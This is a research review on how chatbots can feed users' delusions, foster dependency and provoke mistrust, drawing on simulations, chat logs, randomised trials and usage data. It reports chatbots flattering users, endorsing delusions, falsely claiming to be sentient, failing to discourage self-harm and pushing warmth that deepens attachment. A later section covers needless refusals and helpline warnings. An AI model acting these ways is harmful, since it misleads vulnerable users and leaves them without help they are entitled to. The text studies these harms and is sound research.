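Researchers have studied simulated conversations and the chat logs of people who came to believe something false, looking for evidence of how belief spirals work. They have to consider the possibility that a chatbot may only supply the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway. People have long included radio, television and other technology in their delusions, and the technology did not necessarily make them ill.

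### Simulated users

Osler described how a delusion can be spread across a user and a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), named after the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other, proposes how it might grow there. Training on human ratings makes chatbots sycophantic, meaning they tend to validate whatever users think. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it with a fluent, confident reply. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, so the user becomes surer and states the suspicion more strongly in the next message. Because the chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, the stronger wording makes a stronger endorsement more likely.

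The researchers tested the idea by having copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Each 10-turn conversation opened with the user complaining that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, 10 for each pairing of user and chatbot personas, paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, even after adjusting for how paranoid the receiving side already was. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, where zero would mean no link.

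The chatbot's half of this result is more informative than the user's, because only the chatbot was real. The simulated user was a language model instructed to be paranoid. Language models tend to go along with the text they are given, so the experiment may only show that two such models will agree with each other. A real employee could ask a colleague about the lunch, or lose interest and close the app. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

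In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more like particular people. They found 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. They matched these users with people who wrote in similar ways but posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small language model then used five posts from each user it imitated to simulate that person in 34-turn conversations with three AI models. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In a third set of conversations, the researchers gave the AI model the user's current score before each reply.

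| AI model | Users from psychosis-related forums | Comparison users | Psychosis-related users, with the score given to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The figures are average changes in the score per turn. The rise in the first column is weak evidence that the AI models' replies caused it, because the model imitating the user might have elaborated on its five sample posts whatever reply it got. The last column is stronger evidence that the replies made a difference, at least within the simulation, because the trend reversed even though the simulated users were of the same kind and only the information given to the AI model differed.

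The scores rose fastest in conversations that questioned whether reality is real. In these, the AI models often engaged with the speculation, for example by mentioning that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories. Because that would be a fair answer to a philosophy student, this sort of reinforcement is hard to catch by checking one message at a time. The score is a crude measure. The classifier behind it learned mainly to tell posts in one set of forums from posts in another, so the score may partly reflect the topic, and it matched human ratings of the conversations 76% of the time. Shimgekar and colleagues describe their simulations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

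### The logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Many came from a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. Several believed their chatbot was sentient. One wrote as a prophet and tried to found a church. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy.

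In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used 390,447 messages from these 19 people to test whether users and chatbots influenced each other. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing one.

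In the statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation goes on. The model includes four pathways of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. It measures influence in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

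| Pathway | Strength | Half-life | Average accumulated influence | Share of messages with odds raised more than sevenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

The half-life is the number of messages the influenced party sends before half of the influence fades. Accumulated influence is the total influence, at a given moment, of all earlier delusional messages on a pathway.

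Mehta and colleagues first compared this two-way model with a one-way version, in which the chatbot can echo the user's delusions but has no effect on what the user writes next, as the older explanation would suggest. They compared the models by log-likelihood, which is higher (closer to zero) when a model fits the data better. It was −128,698.67 for the two-way model and −130,192.91 for the one-way model. Doubling the difference gives a test statistic of about 2,988. If the chatbot's messages had no effect on what the user wrote next, a value above about 16 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The chatbots' messages therefore helped a great deal in predicting what users wrote next, even after the model accounted for the users' own earlier messages.

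But the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was the largest, averaging 1.09, nearly three times that of any other pathway. It was also the steadiest, and remained detectable over 17 of the chatbot's messages, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. The chatbot probably influences itself this much because it generates each reply from text that includes its earlier ones. Once that text contains several replies that treat a delusion as true, another such reply is a natural continuation.

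### How the influence fades

A weaker influence can overtake a stronger one if it decays more slowly. In the decay formula, a single delusional message adds *β* × *e*^(−*λn*) to the log-odds that the influenced party's *n*th later message is delusional, where *β* is the strength of the pathway and *λ* is its decay rate (0.693 divided by the half-life). The published decay rates are 1.51 from user to chatbot and 0.86 from chatbot to user.

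| *n* | User's influence on the chatbot | Chatbot's influence on the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The user's influence, 5.68 × exp(−1.51*n*), equals the chatbot's, 1.25 × exp(−0.86*n*), when *n* is ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3, so the chatbot's influence is larger from the third message on. Both are small by then. The chatbot's message raises the odds of a delusional reply by about 10%, and the user's by about 6%.

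The overtaking matters less than it sounds, because message for message the user still influences the chatbot more. Adding up one message's influence over all later messages gives *β* ÷ (exp(*λ*) − 1), which is 1.61 for the user's influence on the chatbot and 0.92 for the reverse. The chatbot's average accumulated influence on the user is nevertheless higher in the logs (0.38 against 0.24), at least partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often. The confidence intervals for those two averages overlap, so it is uncertain which is higher.

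The same sum for the chatbot's influence on itself is 4.03. If no earlier message was delusional, the typical chatbot in the model has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply. After a long unbroken run of its own endorsements, the chance is about 81%, even if none of the user's recent messages were delusional. A typical user's chance of writing a delusional message rises from about 5% to about 51% after a long run of their own delusional messages, and to about 72% if the chatbot has also endorsed the delusion every time. These are rough illustrations from average values, but they suggest that a user deep in a delusion would often continue without the chatbot's encouragement, and more often with it.

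### What the logs leave uncertain

These figures all describe people whose conversations had already gone badly. The participants volunteered because of the harm, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how often such spirals occur or why most users avoid them. Ten of the 19 participants mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight.

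The labels are imperfect too. Most human raters disagreed with about a third of the "delusional" labels on users' messages and a quarter of those on chatbots' messages. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages for context, so a mistake about one message could carry over to the next and look like influence. The definition covers only extreme beliefs, so if the man with the companion app wrote that his friends were talking about him behind his back, his message would probably not be labelled delusional, because the belief is plausible.

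The hardest problem is causation. Mehta and colleagues rely on the principle that causes come before their effects, so if a chatbot's messages influence the user's later ones, they should help to predict them. But something outside the conversation could cause both. Suppose a user has not slept for three nights and is becoming more convinced that he has made a great discovery. His messages grow wilder, and the chatbot agrees with each one before he sends the next. If its agreement reflects his worsening state better than the yes-or-no labels on his own messages do, it would help to predict his next message even if it had no influence on him. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

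*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, and the chatbot validated the belief in 50 of those. The other 52 may include delusions that grew with little agreement from the chatbot, but the accounts are short and many are second-hand, so they could easily omit what a chatbot wrote over several months. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical paper, does not claim that chatbots cause psychosis. It cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07%, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any group as large as ChatGPT's users would be ill without a chatbot.

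### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of the logs come from models that companies have since improved or replaced, so in *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from 18 of the participants to newer models. At each point they gave a model the real conversation up to the user's latest message, including the original chatbot's replies, and collected its answer. They then continued from the original log, so the new answers never affected what came later. Another language model judged whether each answer showed particular behaviours.

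| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm after a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

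The top row exaggerates how badly the original chatbots usually behaved, because the researchers picked stretches of conversation that showed the behaviours they wanted to test. That probably explains much of the gap between the original chatbots and GPT-4o on its second run. The original products may also have used memory or hidden instructions that the test lacked. Such factors are less likely to explain the differences between the newer models, since they all received the same conversations. Companies have since released further models, which these figures do not cover.

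The test measures whether a model can recover when the conversation already contains replies that endorsed a delusion, an ability that matters because of the flywheel. GPT-5.4 usually could, but it did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Length itself seemed to matter, because another 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points even after the researchers controlled for how much of it the earlier replies contained.

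A model can also recognise that something is wrong and still keep the conversation going. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from an imaginary user who slowly becomes psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated the user's state as a possible illness. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on day three, when the user had reported only mild oddities, which the researchers also count as a failure. Each model had only one conversation, and the script stayed the same whatever the model replied, so the study doesn't show which response would have helped a real person.

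*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) finds that the ChatGPT app can behave differently from the underlying models when they are accessed directly, which is how researchers usually test them. A developer's good test results therefore do not guarantee that a deployer's app will behave equally well.

### Causal influence and blame

Replaying the user's logged messages to a different chatbot is a partial version of the replacement test. It shows that some models would have answered very differently, but not that the user would have stayed well. Therapists have found that contradicting a delusion often does not work, and Mehta and colleagues did not study what happened after chatbots refused or corrected their users. There is therefore stronger evidence that a better chatbot was possible than that it would have prevented the harm.

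Like the shares that Mu and Najib calculate, the figures for the four pathways measure causal influence, not blame. The user has by far the strongest immediate influence on the chatbot and often introduces the false belief, but someone who is losing touch with reality may deserve little or no blame for that. It would be just as wrong to automatically blame the company for the chatbot's influence on itself (1.09).

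The four pathways do help show who could have done what. A user can start a new chat, which removes the earlier replies from the text that shapes the next one. But to do so for that reason, the user has to suspect that the conversation has gone wrong, and a growing delusion makes that suspicion less likely. A memory feature can also carry the belief into the new chat. Mehta and colleagues could not measure this because their model treats every conversation as a fresh start.

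Only the companies can change the pathway. The developer can train a model to correct course after a bad reply. The deployer decides how much of an old conversation goes into each new reply. It could also run a separate check on long conversations, as Shimgekar and colleagues did by supplying a score without retraining any model. Such a check infers something close to a medical condition from private messages, so it would need the user's informed consent and clear rules about who sees the result. Because both companies can make these changes, they have a forward-looking responsibility, even if neither was to blame for the first cases.

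Whether a company was to blame depends largely on when the harm occurred. Researchers had described sycophancy by 2023, but a company might reasonably have failed to foresee that it could sustain a delusion over thousands of messages. That excuse became much weaker in 2025, when newspapers reported such cases and former users and families began to sue. Luke Nicholls, a psychology researcher who tested several chatbots on a long delusional conversation, rejects another possible defence, that nobody knew how to build a chatbot that behaved better. PC Gamer quotes him calling the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology".

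The replayed logs largely support him. One company's model endorses a delusion in 1.2% of its answers and another's does so in 62.3%, so the second company cannot plausibly say that all chatbots behave this way.

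## Randomised trials and usage data: how dependency grows

Researchers can study attachment to a chatbot more directly than delusions, by giving volunteers a chatbot for a month and observing the effects. Such trials can test a dependency spiral one step at a time. In the companion case, a sympathetic reply brings the man relief, so he uses the app more. That takes up evenings he might have spent with friends. With fewer alternatives, he needs more comfort, and the app supplies it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites earlier research that described this pattern among companion users, who often turned to AI because they were lonely and could then drift further from people offline.

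One step does not always lead to the next. Someone may feel relief after talking to an app but never return to it, or may talk to it every night instead of watching television. Evidence for one step therefore does not show that the whole loop occurs.

Three trials published in 2025 cover different parts of how dependency grows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, which randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

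In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 of them finished.

The largest trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British adults talk to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Adjusting the model's internal activations produced five versions. The most "relationship-seeking" version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model had access to earlier chats. Another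 1,506 people talked to the model once and answered questions a month later.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) reported the reverse experiment, in which researchers compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with a control group of 319.

| Trial | Relief | More use | Fewer alternatives | Greater need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | No direct measure | Minutes per day | Socialising with people | Loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot |
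| Guingrich and Graziano | No direct measure | Use in the four weeks after the trial | Social health, effects on relationships | Loneliness, wanting company |
| Kirk and colleagues | Mood before and after each chat | Wish for AI companionship in future | Social connectedness | Sadness when chats ended, loneliness |
| *AI Deactivation* | No direct measure | Set by the researchers | Social interaction | Loneliness |

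### Relief and return

There is good evidence of relief, though it is modest and fades. Kirk and colleagues found that the relationship-seeking versions left people's mood about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones did. In the first session, people also rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to about four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

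Design can also make people use a chatbot for longer. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with the expressive voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The trial assigned these formats at random, so the expressive voice probably caused the 42% increase over text.

Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on using Replika or the word game. In the Replika group 14 of 65 had (22%), compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). This counts against the idea that anyone who tries a companion app gets hooked. But these participants had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion, so the result is weaker evidence about people who download Replika because they are lonely.

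### Fewer alternatives

The evidence is weakest for the claim that more use leads to fewer friends. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships between people who used Replika and people who played word games. Their trial of 155 people could have missed a small effect, but the larger trial did not find one either. Its relationship-seeking versions changed a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. That makes a large average effect within a month unlikely.

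Fang and colleagues found a link between use and isolation, but only for the time people chose to spend. The table gives their regression coefficients. A plus sign means a higher score at the end of the month, after adjusting for the score at the start.

| Outcome | Expressive voice instead of text (assigned) | More time per day (chosen) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | +0.03 (not statistically significant) | −0.05 |
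| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Usage time was not randomised, so the spiral-like pattern in the right-hand column may have another cause. For example, a person whose relationship is falling apart may both see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT for longer. The left-hand column compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot, although the voice itself made people talk for longer. If that extra time does any harm, the comparison leaves it out and makes voice look better than it is. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users, and those who talked for longest with the neutral voice socialised less than comparable users of text.

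People assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. So even within one trial, loneliness and dependence did not rise and fall together as the simple version of the loop predicts.

The strongest evidence that AI use can displace human contact comes from a trial in which some participants gave up AI for two weeks. They became less lonely than the control group (a coefficient of −0.099) and interacted more with other people. However, participants' main reasons for using AI included productivity and entertainment as well as companionship, so some may have turned to other people for help rather than company. For example, someone who could not ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may have asked a colleague. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have deliberately spent the time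 with people.

The evidence on companionship itself is still observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal study, reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This matches the order of events in the spiral, although something outside the app, such as a bereavement, could still explain the companion use, the reduced contact and the lower wellbeing.

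### Greater need

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking from wanting, because people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this split. The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions fell, but people given them felt sadder when conversations ended than people given the relationship-avoiding versions, by 6 points out of 100. They also expressed more interest in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

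The difference was less clear in people's behaviour. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

Across all versions of the model, 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less. This pattern was 4.3 percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking version than among those given a relationship-avoiding one. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics increased it by about the same amount. Both together increased it by 9.1 points, close to the sum of the separate effects (8.7). On these figures, the model's warmth and the subject of the conversation contributed separately. A pattern that grows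 out of an interaction can therefore have separable causes, and a developer controls one of them, the model's warmth.

These estimates are rough. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something was ending.

The subject of the conversation also affected one part of attachment, reliance, more than the model's warmth did. Reliance included acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Emotional topics raised it by 8.6 points, while relationship-seeking raised it by only 2.7. People who spent the month on emotional topics also ended it in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers chose the subject in the trial, whereas the man in the companion case chooses to discuss emotional topics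 himself, but on an app that the company offers for exactly that purpose.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial found a possible sign of growing need. After one and two weeks, Replika users scored about half a point higher than word-game players on a five-point scale measuring how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company. The gap had disappeared by day 21. The researchers interpret the higher scores as a desire to connect with other people, which would be a good sign. But the questions did not specify whose company users wanted, so the scores could also mean that the chatbot had made them want more conversation without satisfying that want.

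These trials offer less evidence against the man's memory feature than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on the model's appeal or on people's emotional and social health, though it made the model seem slightly more like a friend. A deployer could fairly cite this in its defence. Its opponents could reply that four weeks of short chats do not test what happens when an app draws on six months of complaints about someone's friends to advise them on a dinner invitation.

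GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B both date from 2024, and companies have since released much more capable models. Kirk and colleagues tried to account for this by testing 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. On the trial's scale, where the unaltered model was 0 and the warmest version was 1, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3. Attachment peaked at 0.5 and was lower at 1, where people found the model excessive. So models were moving towards the level of warmth at which people became most attached. The 2026 deactivation trial reflects more recent use, but it cannot show which features of a model matter.

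### Dependency in ordinary use

Companies can observe far more people than any trial can recruit. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. The study compared "power users", who had been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode at least once, with randomly chosen voice users. Signs of emotional engagement were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. But when 4,076 people from both groups were surveyed in November 2024, the two groups' answers differed only slightly. Only a minority in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend, so many heavy users are evidently using it for something else.

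Signs of reliance are more common on apps built for companionship, though how common depends on what counts as a sign. Nguyen and colleagues coded 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. The most frequent behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which many contented users also do. The signs closest to the spiral were rare. Five users indicated that they did not need to talk to anyone else, and one described returning compulsively.

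Five transcripts held 61% of the messages showing overreliance. This fits the idea that most users are fine and a few are deeply involved. It does not show how those few became so involved, because the transcripts were often short. Half of the users with dated records had histories covering less than a few hours. The study also counts dependency as a harm, so overreliance and harm were bound to overlap somewhat.

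Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a similar automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe potential was rare for all three kinds. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, reached a severe level in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for one or more kinds.

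Among users who showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, most had some human support with gaps in it, and about a quarter seemed to have almost none. A dependency spiral would produce this pattern near its end, but so would people without support seeking out a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone's support had shrunk.

Interviews can cover a longer period, but they rely on people's memories. In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term companion users from Reddit communities for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). Several described themselves as dependent but kept using their companions. One knew that she relied emotionally on ChatGPT and had been shocked when OpenAI suddenly withdrew GPT-4o that August. Another described a model change as a companion "being ripped out of my arms".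 Others kept more distance, including a man who made sure he could always stop using his companion.

The interviews also suggest that users can lose alternatives to the app in a way no company designed. One woman who posted a screenshot of her companion received death and rape threats, and others avoided mentioning theirs because they feared people would think them ill. Eom and colleagues argue that this stigma keeps users from talking to anyone who might help them judge the relationship, which strengthens their reliance on the app. In the companion case, a friend who laughed at the man for talking to his phone could push him towards the app, just as a friend who stopped calling could.

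Eom and colleagues nevertheless locate the harm mainly in platform design. They argue that those with less control bear more responsibility, because companies decide how a companion behaves and whether it continues to exist, while users have to manage the consequences. One participant said that when users complained about unwanted sexual content, a developer told them they must have prompted it. Accounts from twenty volunteers from enthusiasts' forums cannot show that design caused anyone's dependency, and most of the volunteers valued their companions. The point about control is sounder because it does not depend on their accounts. For example, users could not keep GPT-4o if OpenAI chose to withdraw it.

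### From approval to dependency

If design does encourage dependency, it may do so without anyone intending it. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of replies, train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, and use its scores to train the chatbot. These ratings usually cover a single exchange, so they can miss effects that change with repeated use. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a developer who judged the warm versions by the first session would have seen an 11-point advantage in how engaging they were, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth session.

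Claude's users showed a similar tendency. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, for instance after sending a message it had written for them. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A user slowly losing touch with friends is more like the users with false beliefs, since the loss never becomes obvious. This comparison is an inference, because the study did not report ratings for reliance itself.

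The researchers then tested whether a preference model would pass this tendency on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the samples grew, which suggests that the model neither favoured them nor screened them out. It had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a company that trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone might get a worse result.

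The route from a thumbs up to a lonely user therefore includes some links that researchers have measured and others that they infer.

| Link | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| People like warm models at first | Measured in a randomised trial |
| Users approve of some conversations that may work against them | Observed in ratings, for distorted beliefs and delegated judgements and decisions |
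| Training on approval makes models warmer or more agreeable | Inferred; models did become warmer from 2023 to 2025, but the preference-model test showed no clear push |
| Warmer models increase attachment and the wish for AI company | Measured in a randomised trial over four weeks |
| Attached users see less of other people | Inferred for companions; the trials found no average effect |
| Attached users' ratings make the next model warmer still | Inferred |

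In this chain the user contributes a rating, usually without knowing what effect it will have. The developer decides how much that rating counts and how soon after the conversation to ask for it.

### Why the trials and the usage data disagree

Heavy chatbot users are on average lonelier and more dependent than light users, yet assigning people a companion chatbot for a few weeks does not make them lonelier on average. This is probably partly because lonely people use chatbots more. Low use in the trials may also be part of the reason. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, much less than a man who spends every evening on his phone.

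Averages can also hide rare harms. In the earlier invented example, a memory feature led one user in 10,000 to withdraw from friends. If a trial gave that feature to 2,000 people, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them would be affected this way. The trials therefore cannot rule out a harm this rare, though a large company's usage data might reveal it.

The claim that no actor is the source looks weak for attachment. Kirk and colleagues kept the users and the task the same on average, replaced a warm model with a reserved one, and found less attachment. This is close to the replacement test, and a developer or deployer chooses between such models. But isolation is what harmed the man, and no trial has shown that a more careful company would have prevented it. He might also have withdrawn if he had used a colder app or watched television instead.

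The companies' ignorance is now harder to defend. OpenAI helped report in March 2025 that heavy use was associated with dependence and less socialising, and Anthropic's researchers reported in January 2026 that users' approval could be misleading. A company can also look for long-term patterns without employees reading private chats. OpenAI did this for about 6,000 heavy voice users over three months by linking automatic labels to their accounts, which is roughly the check that the man's deployer never made.

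## Studies of how mistrust between people and AI systems grows

The man's growing attachment would have shown in the deployer's records. If he had become wary of the app instead, his messages would have grown shorter and vaguer until they stopped, and the deployer might have recorded him as a customer who had lost interest. Mistrust is therefore harder to study than dependency, and researchers have mostly measured its growth one step at a time.

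A mistrust spiral can start when an AI system makes an error, refuses a request or gives a needless helpline number. The user may then leave out context, pay less attention to the system's output or find a way around it. With less information or stricter rules, the system performs worse for that user, who becomes even more guarded.

### From managers to software

In 1972 the management scholar Dale Zand described how mistrust between people can reinforce itself. Someone who distrusts a colleague withholds information, resists the colleague's influence and tries to keep control. The colleague notices and does the same, which seems to confirm the original suspicion. Zand gave groups of business executives the same facts about a difficult manufacturing and marketing problem, but briefed half the groups to expect trusting behaviour and half to expect the opposite. The groups that expected trust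 did much better, for instance at clarifying goals and exchanging realistic information. The experiment shows that expectations alone can change how well a group works, but Zand did not follow the groups long enough to see mistrust build up.

Unlike a person, a chatbot has no suspicions to confirm. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, use the term "artificial trust" for a machine's internal estimate of whether to rely on someone. In a companion app, the nearest equivalent is a filter that decides which messages trigger a helpline number. The deployer sets the filter's sensitivity, so it can change the software's half of the loop overnight. But the man sees only the helpline number, whereas one of Zand's executives could have asked a colleague why he was being so secretive. The filter's settings also usually apply to everyone, so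 tightening them because of one person's messages affects people who did nothing to prompt the change.

The loop can run within one conversation, or across many if the system has the kind of lasting memory that *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) discusses. Rules and training data change more slowly and affect whole groups of users.

Tielman and colleagues write that studies involving both a person and a machine typically measure only the person's trust. They add that a machine's estimate of a person's trustworthiness is nearly impossible to check, because the person's actual trustworthiness is hard to measure. If the filter wrongly treats the man as a danger to himself, the deployer may never find out.

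### Errors and false alarms

The timing of an AI system's error affects how much trust people lose in it. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images with either no mistakes or one false alarm about something harmless. The researchers varied how serious the false alarm was and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

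On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. One participant said the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". The study found clear differences between particular conditions only in the military setting, not in the social media one.

A false alarm in a companion app may often come at the end of a conversation, for example if the man mentions a dark thought, receives a helpline number and closes the app. The experiment suggests that the end is a bad time for a mistake, although its participants were judging pictures and not talking about their own lives. They also reported their trust after a single short session, so the study does not show whether any of them would have stopped using the system.

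Mistrust after an error doesn't always grow. Some participants who saw the classifier fail on the first social media image regained trust in it as it got the rest right. In an older experiment that Freel and colleagues cite, people kept relying on an engine-monitoring system even after a simulated catastrophic failure. But a system's later successes can restore trust only if people keep using it.

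Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an otherwise accurate system after seeing it fail once. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) write in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that operators who disagree with a machine commonly ignore it and rely on their own judgement. They then lose the benefit of whatever the machine does better than they do, as well as the chance to learn how to work with it.

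Too many warnings have a similar effect. Ahmed and colleagues describe alert fatigue in hospitals, where staff who receive excessive or redundant warnings become less responsive to critical ones. Someone using an AI companion who has dismissed ten needless helpline messages may also dismiss the eleventh when he needs it.

### Refusals and safety messages

Experiments with language models show that people dislike refusals, but they do not show that refusals make people distrust everything else a system says. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies to questions that might be harmless or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. They gave each participant a motive for asking and varied the reply from a full answer to a flat refusal. Flat refusals most reduced ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use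 the model again. Vague answers, which gave general information but no usable detail, reduced them less than half as much. The participant's motive made almost no difference to the ratings.

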